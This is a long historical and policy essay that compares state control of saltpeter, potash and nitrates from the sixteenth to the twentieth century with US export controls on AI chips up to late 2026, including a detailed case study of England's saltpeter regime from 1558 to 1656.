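# State Control of Saltpeter, Potash and Nitrates as a Precedent for Controlling AI Chips

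## The materials, the chips and the ways states control them

Saltpeter, the common name for potassium nitrate, makes up about three quarters of gunpowder by weight. From the sixteenth century to the twentieth, governments that wanted guns, and later high explosives, had to secure saltpeter or some other nitrate, and many also tried to keep it from their enemies. Since October 2022 the United States has pursued a comparable policy, aimed mainly at China, toward AI chips, the processors that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nitrates and AI chips are both enabling inputs, meaning that nobody can produce a particular military or industrial capability at scale without them. Both are also dual-use, with civilian and military applications, so a state that restricts them hurts farmers, glassmakers or cloud companies as well as armies.

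### Why gunpowder needs saltpeter

Gunpowder is a mixture of roughly 75 parts saltpeter, 15 parts charcoal and 10 parts sulfur. The charcoal and sulfur are fuel. An ordinary fire draws its oxygen from the air, but air cannot reach a charge at the closed end of a gun barrel, so the powder has to carry its own oxygen. Saltpeter supplies it, since oxygen accounts for nearly half the weight of potassium nitrate. In simplified form the reaction is:

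2 KNO₃ + S + 3 C → K₂S + N₂ + 3 CO₂

The hot nitrogen and carbon dioxide drive the shot. By weight, the left side of the equation is about 75 percent saltpeter, 13 percent carbon and 12 percent sulfur, close to the recipe gunners found by trial and error. Real powder burns less cleanly, and more than half of it turns into smoke and soot.

For most states, saltpeter was the hardest ingredient of gunpowder to obtain. Charcoal was available wherever there was wood, and the recipe needs little sulfur. A powder maker who runs short of saltpeter cannot simply use much less of it. The recipes in a Chinese military manual of the 1040s contained at most 50 percent saltpeter, and they produced incendiaries, not explosives.

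### From dung to potassium nitrate

Nitrates dissolve easily, so rain washes them out of most soils. They build up where earth is rich in animal waste and sheltered from the weather, as under a stable or a dovecote. Smith's *Saltpetre in medieval gunpowder; Calcium or Potassium Nitrate?* describes how makers could also create these conditions on purpose. They heaped dung, urine and vegetable matter together and let the heap rot, which released ammonia. Soil bacteria called *Nitrosomonas* turned the ammonia into nitrite, and others called *Nitrobacter* turned the nitrite into nitrate. Both need neutral or slightly alkaline surroundings, but rotting matter is acidic, so the makers added lime.

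Water poured through the ripe earth dissolves the nitrate and comes out as a liquor containing calcium, sodium and potassium. Calcium nitrate is close to useless in a gun. It draws moisture from the air until it dissolves into a puddle, and a Danish group that made powder with it found the mixture hard to ignite, though Smith notes that the group never formally published the result. The remedy was potash, the potassium salts that people leached from wood ash. Its main component, potassium carbonate, trades partners with the calcium nitrate:

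Ca(NO₃)₂ + K₂CO₃ → 2 KNO₃ + CaCO₃

The calcium carbonate (chalk) does not dissolve and settles out. The maker then boils the liquor down and lets it cool. Boiling water holds more than 240 grams of potassium nitrate per 100 grams of water, but ice-cold water holds only about 13, so most of the nitrate crystallizes as the liquor cools. Common salt dissolves almost as well in cold water as in hot, so it stays in the liquor.

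The Syrian writer Hasan al-Rammah described the wood-ash step in the thirteenth century. The first account in western literature, by the Italian Vannoccio Biringuccio, came in the sixteenth. Some historians have inferred from that gap that early European powder contained calcium nitrate. Smith rejects the inference, and his best evidence is a flame test in a German gunners' manual of the early fifteenth century, which gives a blue flame as the sign of good saltpeter. Potassium burns lilac, which a translator could easily render as blue, while calcium burns brick red.

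Saltpeter production required both nitrate-bearing earth and potash. Potash took a great deal of wood to make, and soapboilers and glassmakers also wanted it.

### The other nitrates

By the nineteenth century, saltpeter was one of several related compounds that mattered to armies. The table shows what each one is and who else wanted it.

| Material | Where it comes from | Military use | Civilian uses |
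|---|---|---|---|
| Saltpeter (potassium nitrate, KNO₃) | Nitrate-bearing earth treated with potash | Gunpowder | Curing meat, glass, fireworks, fertilizer |
| Potash (potassium salts) | Wood ash, later mines | Making saltpeter | Soap, glass, fertilizer |
| Chilean nitrate (sodium nitrate, NaNO₃) | Mines in the Atacama Desert | Raw material for nitric acid and saltpeter | Fertilizer, industrial chemicals |
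| Ammonia (NH₃) | By-product of coking coal, later synthesis from air | Raw material for nitric acid | Fertilizer, refrigeration |
| Nitric acid (HNO₃) | Chilean nitrate and sulfuric acid, later ammonia and air | Guncotton, nitroglycerin, TNT | Fertilizer, dyes, metalworking |
| Ammonium nitrate (NH₄NO₃) | Ammonia and nitric acid | Filling for shells and bombs, mixed with TNT | Fertilizer, blasting in mines |

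Gunpowder is a mixture that requires potassium nitrate. Chilean nitrate absorbs too much moisture for good military gunpowder, but chemists could treat it with potassium chloride to make conversion saltpeter. The high explosives that displaced gunpowder in the later nineteenth century are compounds made by treating cotton, glycerin or toluene with nitric acid, which can be made from any suitable nitrate. Chilean nitrate was the main traded source until the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from atmospheric nitrogen and hydrogen, gave industrial states another.

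Fertilizer appears in every row of the table. A government that restricts nitrates also restricts food production, and it is hard to tell a farmer's order from an arsenal's.

### Five kinds of control

States have tried to control these materials in five main ways:

- Requisition at home: a state takes the input from its own people. The English crown commissioned men, known as saltpetermen, to dig nitrate-bearing earth on private land.
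- Control at source: a state or its agent holds the place or the firms that produce the input. After its conquest of Bengal in 1757, the English East India Company controlled the saltpeter of Bihar, on which its Dutch and French rivals also relied.
- Export licensing: sellers need government permission for each sale or class of sales abroad. American firms need it to ship advanced AI chips to China.
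- Blockade: a navy or army stops the input on its way to the enemy. From 1914 the Royal Navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate.
- A cartel: sellers agree to limit output and raise prices, or buyers agree not to bid against each other. Chile's nitrate producers formed the first kind in 1884, and the Allied governments formed the second during the First World War.

Requisition secures a state's own supply but does not affect an enemy's. Members of a sellers' cartel normally want customers to keep buying, but at a higher price. Control at source, licensing and blockade can all deny an input to a rival. A blockade fails when goods slip past it at sea or cross a land border, a license fails when the buyer passes the goods on after the sale, and control at source fails when a second source appears.

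### What an AI chip is and who makes one

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Each multiplication is simple and few depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units working at once is much faster than a general-purpose processor. Large models need thousands of these chips working together, so the speed of the memory and of the links between chips also matters.

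US regulators measure a chip's computing power as "total processing performance", or TPP, which is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200, a chip at the center of recent disputes, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

Few firms can design or make these chips. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design most of those for sale outside China, while Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200 for Nvidia. The chipmaking tools also come from a few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands, whose lithography machines print the circuit patterns on silicon, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The United States therefore comes close to controlling the chips at their source,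 but it shares that control with allied governments. To reach chips made abroad, it applies a "foreign direct product rule", which extends American licensing to foreign goods made with American technology.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain to develop and deploy frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. This reasoning treats chips as an enabling input. It holds only if computing power limits what a developer can build and the developer cannot get enough of it elsewhere.

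### US chip rules from 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad rule on October 7, 2022, covering advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced semiconductors. The main control applied to chips that exceeded both a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a threshold for the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips made for China with slower links.

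The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. From November 17, 2023, exporters also needed a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. Nvidia designed another chip to comply with the new limits, the H20, which has low computing power but fast memory.

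The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives January 13, 2025, as the date of the rule and May 15 as the deadline for most compliance. The rule would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions that varied by country. It would also have placed the first controls on the weights of some AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. Industry and allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, though it left the text in the regulations.

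The US government reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025. In April the administration told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the legal change on January 15, 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse applications to send such chips to China, but under the new policy they judge each case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, a ceiling just above AMD's MI325X and well below Nvidia's newer Blackwell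 generation. An exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, that shipments to China will not exceed half the volume shipped to users in the United States, and that the buyer will screen remote users. An American laboratory must test samples before export. The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the country first, where they incur a 25 percent tariff.

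US controls on AI chips ran into reluctance from the buyer, a difficulty that few restrictions on saltpeter faced. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting entry. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

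Other changes in 2026 concerned third countries. On May 31 the agency confirmed that the 2023 license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied. The half-withdrawn diffusion rule had made this unclear, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened its controls on the United Arab Emirates, whose government and approved companies can now buy advanced chips without a license.

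The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It addresses remote access, the use of AI chips in another country over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center, or a linked group of them, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s, a small cluster by frontier AI standards. Data centers already above this threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

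The same rule added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for buyers headquartered in the United States. It also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The new rule's terms may still change, since the agency is taking public comments until January 19, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, some of the agency's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable.

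All of this is regulation, which an administration can rewrite by itself. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not put chip controls of this kind into statute, but it was close. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, also reports his endorsement. Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, although this year's bill passed the House in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

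The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including ASML's and Tokyo Electron's, and give allied governments 150 days to align their rules.

The Chip Security Act deals with chips after they leave the country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Either periodic audits at the buyer's site or a signal from the chip that verifies its location would satisfy the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But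 Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia representatives telling him, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

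## Three views on whether control of an input can last

A law that forced exporters to track their chips would make American controls easier to enforce, but people who study embargoes disagree about how long even well-enforced controls can last. Some think a state can control an essential input for as long as it holds the source. Others think control defeats itself because it leads buyers to smuggle, use less and build substitutes. A third group assumes that control will eventually fail and asks whether the time gained justifies the drawbacks.

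### Control lasts while a state holds the source

James Frey (2009), in *The Indian Saltpeter Trade, the Military Revolution, and the Rise of Britain*, makes a strong historical claim for lasting control. He argues that the East India Company's conquest of Bengal gave Britain about 70 percent of the world's saltpeter production and "unassailable control" over its most important source. Rivals could make saltpeter at home, but in most of Western Europe that meant burning scarce wood and taking manure that farmers wanted. Domestic saltpeter cost about three times as much as Indian saltpeter. The heaps of waste used to make it also took a year to ripen, so a state that lost its imports when war broke out had to rely heavily on its stockpile. Britain had enough powder to train its soldiers with live rounds and to arm its allies against Napoleon. David Cressy, in *Saltpeter*, likewise credits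 Indian imports with helping to make Britain a global power, while France and revolutionary America had to look for other sources.

Frey calls his account partial and says that British military power rested more on finance and management than on saltpeter. The Company lost money on saltpeter in most years. Britain did not usually try to deny its rivals saltpeter. In peacetime the French and Dutch could buy Indian saltpeter in amounts that the Company set, and in wartime the Company could cut them off. According to Frey, the aim was to raise revenue and make rivals completely dependent. A modern government that copied this policy would keep selling chips to China while retaining the option to ban sales.

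Uranium is a common model for lasting control in the debate over chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, and cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power behind a model and its scores on standard tests. Few companies can make the chips, much as few organizations can enrich uranium. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count and inspect them, unlike algorithms. Designers could also make chips that check their location and shut down if moved abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites as precedents the international groups that coordinate controls on nuclear material and chemical-weapon ingredients, and credits export controls with helping to keep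 catastrophes from such weapons rare.

Their main targets, however, are terrorists and small pariah states. Between superpowers they rely on deterrence, and they hope China will guard its own chips for the same reason the United States wanted post-Soviet Russia to guard its uranium. Their claim is much easier to defend than a claim about China would be, because a terrorist group cannot build a chip industry no matter how long it has.

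*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares computing power to oil and steelmaking capacity, which were also scarce, concentrated and controllable. Both comparisons also give reason to doubt that control can last. For example, a large industrial state that lacks steel mills can build them.

### Control defeats itself

The American economist Mancur Olson denied that any good is essential in itself. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he asked how Britain, which depended more on trade than any other nation, came through the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars without famine. As Mark Harrison recounts in the VoxEU column *Economic warfare* (2019), Olson answered that a rich country uses food in many ways, only some of which keep people alive. He wrote that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury". When supplies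 shrink, people give up the luxuries first. Before the Second World War, nearly two-thirds of Britain's calories came from abroad. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, yet calories per person barely changed.

Olson had already applied the idea to bombing. Between August and October 1943, American aircraft largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. German arms production hardly changed. Manufacturers switched to plain bearings in the many machines where those would do, saved ball bearings for the machines that needed them, and rebuilt the lost capacity in scattered plants. Olson criticized methods of choosing targets that assumed every product needs a fixed amount of each input, which would make the loss of any one input crippling.

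Gunpowder's recipe is nearly fixed, but a state can still use less powder. Frey lists miners, hunters, slave traders and ships firing salutes among gunpowder's peacetime customers. He also describes a Dutch method of boring cannon, developed in 1747, that got more force out of a small charge. Olson's argument therefore holds even when the recipe is fixed, provided that some of the finished product goes to unimportant uses or that soldiers can get the same effect from less of it.

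Olson thought that blockades can succeed. He held that substitution works best in a rich economy that has lost only part of its supply, and he gave German oil as a case where it failed. Germany had almost no natural oil reserves and already relied on synthetic fuel, which was itself a substitute. In the summer of 1944, Allied bombing permanently pushed output at the synthetic plants below consumption, and in August Germany lost access to Romania's oilfields. When the German army attacked in the Ardennes that December, its plans depended on capturing Allied fuel.

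In *H200*, the technology-policy analyst James Lewis extends the case to modern export controls. In the 1990s Washington restricted computers and processors by MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a predecessor of today's TPP. Buyers could link several weaker, unrestricted chips to match a restricted one. Ordinary products also improved so fast that the threshold kept going out of date. A 1999 commercial mocked this by showing tanks surrounding a Mac. The remote-access rule of November 2026 partly solves the problem of linked chips, because it counts a data center's total computing power. Regulators still have no remedy for outdated thresholds except to keep rewriting the rules.

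Lewis also describes customers who became competitors after the United States refused to sell to them. Turkey built its own drones after Washington refused to sell it any, and many observers now prefer them to American ones. When Washington blocked satellite exports, Europe subsidized its own component makers, and manufacturers advertised their satellites as free of American controls. Lewis grants that controls can make a rival's weapons more expensive and less capable, but thinks the effect is too small to make up for the harm to American industry.

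A list of failures cannot show how often controls fail, and several of Lewis's cases involve goods that other countries were well placed to make. Lewis names an exception in the American controls on designs for military jet engine components, which succeeded and protected know-how as much as finished products. *The China AI panic misses what history keeps teaching us*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, limits the pattern of failure to fields where knowledge is already widespread and substitutes are feasible, and adds that frontier AI "may prove more bottlenecked". Its examples of the pattern include BeiDou, the satellite navigation system that China built after Europe pushed it out of the Galileo project.

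Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a company short of chips can still improve its models through more efficient algorithms. It accepts that controlling hardware made sense in the Cold War, when hardware almost entirely determined computing power, but concludes that now "any single point of control will be circumvented". It recommends adding controls on large training runs, on cloud customers and on how people use finished models. One difficulty with this argument is that better algorithms also help the side with more chips. They reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, but they do not necessarily narrow the gap between the two sides.

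Denying rivals an input may also speed up their search for substitutes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that this worry grew after a Chinese-made 7-nanometer chip, more advanced than many had expected, appeared in Huawei phones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that further measures, such as controls built into chips, would probably give rivals more reason to develop their own computing industry.

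### Control buys time

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). No treaty bound the members, and Soviet buyers got around the restrictions through smuggling, espionage and third countries. In the most notorious case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools that made its submarines quieter. Even so, Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom broadly worked.

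If the technology embargo on the Soviet Union worked, it did so by delaying Soviet progress. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, cites two expert judgments. Maurice Mountain, who directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson, who wrote a major study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power.

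This is fairly weak evidence, because Mountain was rating his own program and the CIA revealed shortly afterwards that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The Soviet economy was also bad at using the technology it obtained. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes most of the Soviet lag to this kind of inefficiency and warns that Chinese firms are much better at absorbing foreign technology. If CoCom did gain two to five years, similar controls may gain less time against China.

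A defender of chip controls can accept all this. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, says that even the most effective controls can only "throw sand in the gears" of China's effort. That may be enough if the next few years matter more than later ones. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how good its AI systems are. A country with ten times as many chips as another can run roughly ten times as many copies of an equally good model. And if AI speeds up AI research, a country with a lead of two or three years may be able to widen it. Controls can serve this purpose despite some smuggling, as long as the state imposing them keeps enough of the chips for long enough.

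Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is one such defender. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he points to signs that the controls are working and argues that AI chips differ from the industries in which China has replaced foreign suppliers. Harrison's account of the blockades of the two world wars in *Economic Warfare* (2023) fits this position. The blockades were meant to narrow the enemy's choices by limiting its supplies, so they could succeed without causing a collapse.

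The argument from delay is hard to test because nobody can observe when the Soviet Union would have caught up without CoCom, or when China would match American chips without the present rules. A defender can always say that things would have been worse without controls. The value of a lead also depends on how well the government uses the extra years.

### The precedents that writers on chips cite

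Controls on AI chips are often compared to controls on nuclear weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called the American rules of 2022 and 2023 the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. According to the paper, the rules depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The rules do not provide any of these abilities.

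In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a worldwide system for pausing dangerous training runs. They draw on nuclear non-proliferation, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser successor to CoCom that lets each member decide on its own exports. Galeev and Sastry prefer CoCom as a guide, though they note that China, unlike the Soviet Union, can retaliate by withholding rare earths, sells technology to the world, and recruits engineers from leading foreign chip companies.

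Each of these precedents is an imperfect match for AI chips. Few civilian businesses want enriched uranium, while millions of people use AI chips every day. CoCom faced a rival with a dysfunctional economy. Nitrates are a harder test of whether control can last, because they had a huge civilian market and some of the states that lost access to them had strong industries and good chemists.

A long comparison of saltpeter and chip controls is hard to find, though one may exist. Ding and Dafoe's *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) at least puts nitrates and chips in the same frame. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe ask which assets deserve attention from the highest levels of government, and they rate an asset by multiplying three factors:

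strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction, so firms left to themselves will not do what the country needs. Nationalization is the degree to which that cost or benefit falls on one nation rather than equally on its rivals. Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores close to zero on any of them is not strategic.

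Ding and Dafoe use nitrates from 1914 to 1918 as their model example of a "dependency-strategic" asset, and they list integrated circuits in the same table. Dependence on a foreign input becomes a strategic problem when the input matters, private buyers do not insure the country against losing it, and a rival gains from the loss. Nitrates met all three conditions. Germany needed them for both shells and crops. Before the war, a German importer had little reason to store a year's supply of Chilean nitrate, since the firm would pay for the warehouse and the army would get most of the benefit. If the Royal Navy stopped the ships, Germany would suffer and its enemies would gain.

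According to a footnote in the same work, uranium ore once looked scarce but proved plentiful. Mines are therefore a poor place to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and enrichment, which few can do, is a better one. A state that wants to control an input at its source has to pick the stage of production with the fewest producers, which may be far from the raw material.

### Where the views part

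Four questions separate the three views. The table gives the answer that each view implies.

| Question | Control lasts | Control defeats itself | Control buys time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a state hold the source? | Yes, if few places or firms can produce the input | Only until denial or high prices bring in new producers | For some years |
| How large is leakage? | Too small to meet the buyer's needs | Large enough to meet the most important needs | Considerable, but the buyer pays more and gets less |
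| How long does substitution take, and does control shorten it? | Decades, or longer than the buyer can wait; control makes little difference | A few years, and control shortens it | Several years; control may shorten it, but some delay remains |
| Does the delay repay its cost? | Yes, because the denial lasts | No, because the controlling state loses sales, allies and later influence | That depends on what each side does with the time |

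Control of a source depends partly on geography or skill and partly on politics. Britain ruled Bihar, but the United States needs Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands to cooperate. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, likened controls that one country imposes alone to "damming half the river". *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that CoCom's members quarreled even though they faced a common enemy. Their list of restricted goods also kept growing, which made the list harder to enforce and gave members more reason to defect.

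How much leakage matters depends on what the buyer needs. Suppose a country's armed forces use a tenth of all the chips it would normally buy. A control that stops 80 percent of the supply still leaves twice what the military requires, and a determined government will make sure the military gets its share. The same control would badly hurt an effort to use AI throughout the economy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* draws this distinction. Supporters of chip controls say they want to deny China the economy-wide benefits of AI, and the paper considers that logic sensible. But it argues that if frontier AI is a weapon that a rival intends to use, export controls are unlikely to prevent it.

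Lead time, the interval between a cut-off and the day a substitute meets the buyer's needs, depends on what the substitute requires. Germany quickly replaced ball bearings with plain bearings, but building a new chip industry takes many years. It is harder to tell whether control shortens lead time, because a buyer may want independence even without it. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that China does, though earlier American bans may have prompted them.

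Whether a ban is worthwhile depends largely on those two unknowns. If a country with free access to imports would become self-sufficient in ten years, and a ban would shorten that to six, the ban gives the controlling state six years with a weaker rival. But the controlling state loses ten years of sales and, in the last four, the ability to cut off its rival in a crisis. Britain made the opposite choice in peacetime, selling saltpeter to France and the Netherlands.

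A country that restricts exports risks retaliation as well as lost sales. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* notes that Beijing has answered American controls by requiring licenses for exports of rare earths and critical minerals, so each side can now withhold something the other needs. A cut-off can also provoke the war it was meant to prevent or win. Harrison points out that American oil sanctions triggered Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

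## Can a state control an input found everywhere? England, 1558 to 1656

When Elizabeth I came to the throne in 1558, England imported as much as 90 percent of its saltpeter, according to Cressy. Foreign rulers could stop the shipments. Even Elizabeth's predecessor Mary, who was married to the king of Spain, needed his license to ship saltpeter and gunpowder home, according to Malden's *A History of Surrey* (1905). Elizabeth was a Protestant and could expect less help, so her government set out to find saltpeter in England. It was plentiful, but because it formed under stables, barns and dovecotes all over the country, there was no mine or port that the crown could seize. The crown had to control the people who owned the ground, dug it, carted the saltpeter and made it into powder.

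England depended on foreign suppliers more than its gunpowder purchases suggested. *The Role of the Government in the Import Substitution of Sailcloth*, a doctoral thesis by Morris (2000), shows from official accounts that domestic mills made 82 percent of the powder the crown bought between 1559 and 1561. But the mills used foreign saltpeter, so cutting off foreign supplies would have stopped domestic production as well as powder imports.

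The crown also tried new sellers. Morocco's rulers had saltpeter but would exchange it only for cannonballs, and later for ship timber. Portugal objected to England arming Morocco. English merchants licensed for the trade lost money on saltpeter in each of the first two years they imported any. By one account that Morris cites, Morocco stopped exports in 1590 because its ruler wanted the saltpeter for himself.

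### Growing saltpeter, then digging for it

In March 1561 Elizabeth agreed to pay Gerrard Honricke, a German captain, £300 to write down how to make saltpeter in heaps of earth and dung, and to teach the method to her subjects. The crown promised two London tradesmen a monopoly on the manufacture, which would lapse if it did not prove useful within a year. The crown would pay them either the Antwerp price or a penny a pound less than the English price. Morris calculates that at a saving of a penny a pound, the crown would recover the £300 after buying 72,000 pounds of saltpeter, well within a year.

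Efforts to grow saltpeter on a large scale had little success. Cressy describes elaborate proposals for central works on the continental model, but the Privy Council, which ran the government day to day, instead commissioned men to dig wherever nitrate had already formed. This avoided building heaps and waiting a year for them to ripen, and much of the cost fell on the owners of the stables where the men dug.

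According to Malden, a saltpeterman's commission let him enter and dig in dovecotes, barns, stables, stalls, outhouses and empty cellars, but not in the rest of an inhabited house. He had to level the ground afterwards and rebuild anything he pulled down, and he normally had to wait four years before digging at the same site again. Dovecotes were the best sites, and in 1604 the powdermakers called them "the chiefest nurses of saltpetre". They offered to work in them for only half an hour a day, to avoid disturbing the birds, and to pay for any pigeons or eggs lost. In 1625 Charles I allowed two hours a day.

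The Privy Council, and from 1620 a group of commissioners, gave each saltpeterman a quota and a district, usually two or more counties. In 1630 the weekly quotas ranged from one hundredweight (112 pounds) to ten. Local cart owners had to carry the saltpeter at a fixed rate, which began at 4 pence a mile, had risen to 8 by 1617 and fell back to 4 in 1627. Saltpetermen could demand carts even during sowing or harvest. Carters from Kingston, near London, complained that saltpetermen paid them for only seven miles of an eighteen-mile journey, then took another 18 pence off each load.

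The saltpeterman then had to sell everything to one buyer, the crown's powdermaker, at a price the crown fixed. In the 1620s and 1630s this was 63 shillings and 4 pence a hundredweight. Malden cites a paper of 1636 that put the cost of making a hundredweight in England at 75 shillings, and the price of saltpeter from North Africa at 45. If the 75-shilling figure is right, a saltpeterman who kept to the rules lost money on every sale. Some also paid for their commissions. One said in 1628 that his cost him £1,700 a year in rent to the Duke of Buckingham, the king's favorite.

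After the Spanish Armada of 1588, the crown gave one group of powdermakers, led by the Evelyn family of Surrey, a monopoly on gunpowder. They supplied the royal stores at 8 pence a pound, and later at 7, and could sell their surplus to merchants for 10. An official had estimated in 1564 that powder cost almost 9 pence a pound to make. The Evelyns therefore probably earned their profit from private customers, and the crown had to suppress rival powdermakers to keep those customers paying.

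### Paving, bribes and secret mills

Owners of stables and dovecotes had good reason to stop saltpeter from forming. Some paved their floors, and others dug up the rich earth and spread it on their fields. The crown responded by forbidding them to lay stone, brick or boards in these buildings, where the floor had to be "good and mellow earth". In 1634 a saltpeterman sent the Admiralty a list of people in Oxfordshire and Warwickshire who had carted the earth away from their dovecotes. He feared that others would copy them unless the government acted.

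A landowner could also pay the saltpeterman to leave his dovecote or his cart alone. James I tried to stop these payments in 1624, but both sides benefited, so neither was likely to report them. Early in his reign, when Venice wanted to buy English saltpeter, its envoys had concluded that they would have to bribe the king's ministers too.

Saltpetermen diverted saltpeter to illegal mills, which could pay more than the crown. Judith Ufland's commentary on *1668, William Baber, a gunpowder maker, requests payment for providing powder*, a petition to Charles II, follows one family of illegal powdermakers in Bristol. The authorities outlawed William Baber, his son and a relative in 1603. By 1631 a William Baber and another Bristol powdermaker were bartering with a saltpeterman, Thomas Hilliard, for "great quantities of his Majesty's saltpetre", which they moved at night in closed sacks and barrels.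 Such makers could work out of sight in the wooded valleys of the countryside.

The crown had no police force and relied on mayors and justices of the peace to find illegal mills, but in practice the monopolist usually reported his rivals. Walter Parker of Dorset, whom officials arrested in 1635, said he had been making powder since 1588. Officials noticed Robert Davies of Middlesex because he set his neighbor's house on fire. Offenders lost their stock and might go to prison, but Morris finds that many started again. Anyone could learn to make powder from a small book. The crown worked harder to keep this knowledge out of Ireland, where making saltpeter or powder carried the death penalty.

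Exceptions to the monopoly were hard to withdraw. During a shortage in 1624, the government let the East India Company make gunpowder for its own ships. The company built mills near Windsor Forest, but in 1625 officials ordered it to stop because the work might disturb the deer. It obtained a new license, moved to Surrey and was soon selling powder to the public, which the license did not allow. The Privy Council made it surrender the license in 1632, but later that year its powdermaker finished another 100 barrels and planned to make more.

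### How much the policy achieved

The system worked when the crown paid its bills. From 1600 to 1602 the Evelyns supplied all the powder they owed, and the crown paid them in full. By 1602 they had so much left over that officials recommended letting the Dutch have some, although England had once bought much of its powder in the Low Countries. Cressy estimates that saltpeter dug in England met up to half of the kingdom's needs by the end of Elizabeth's reign in 1603.

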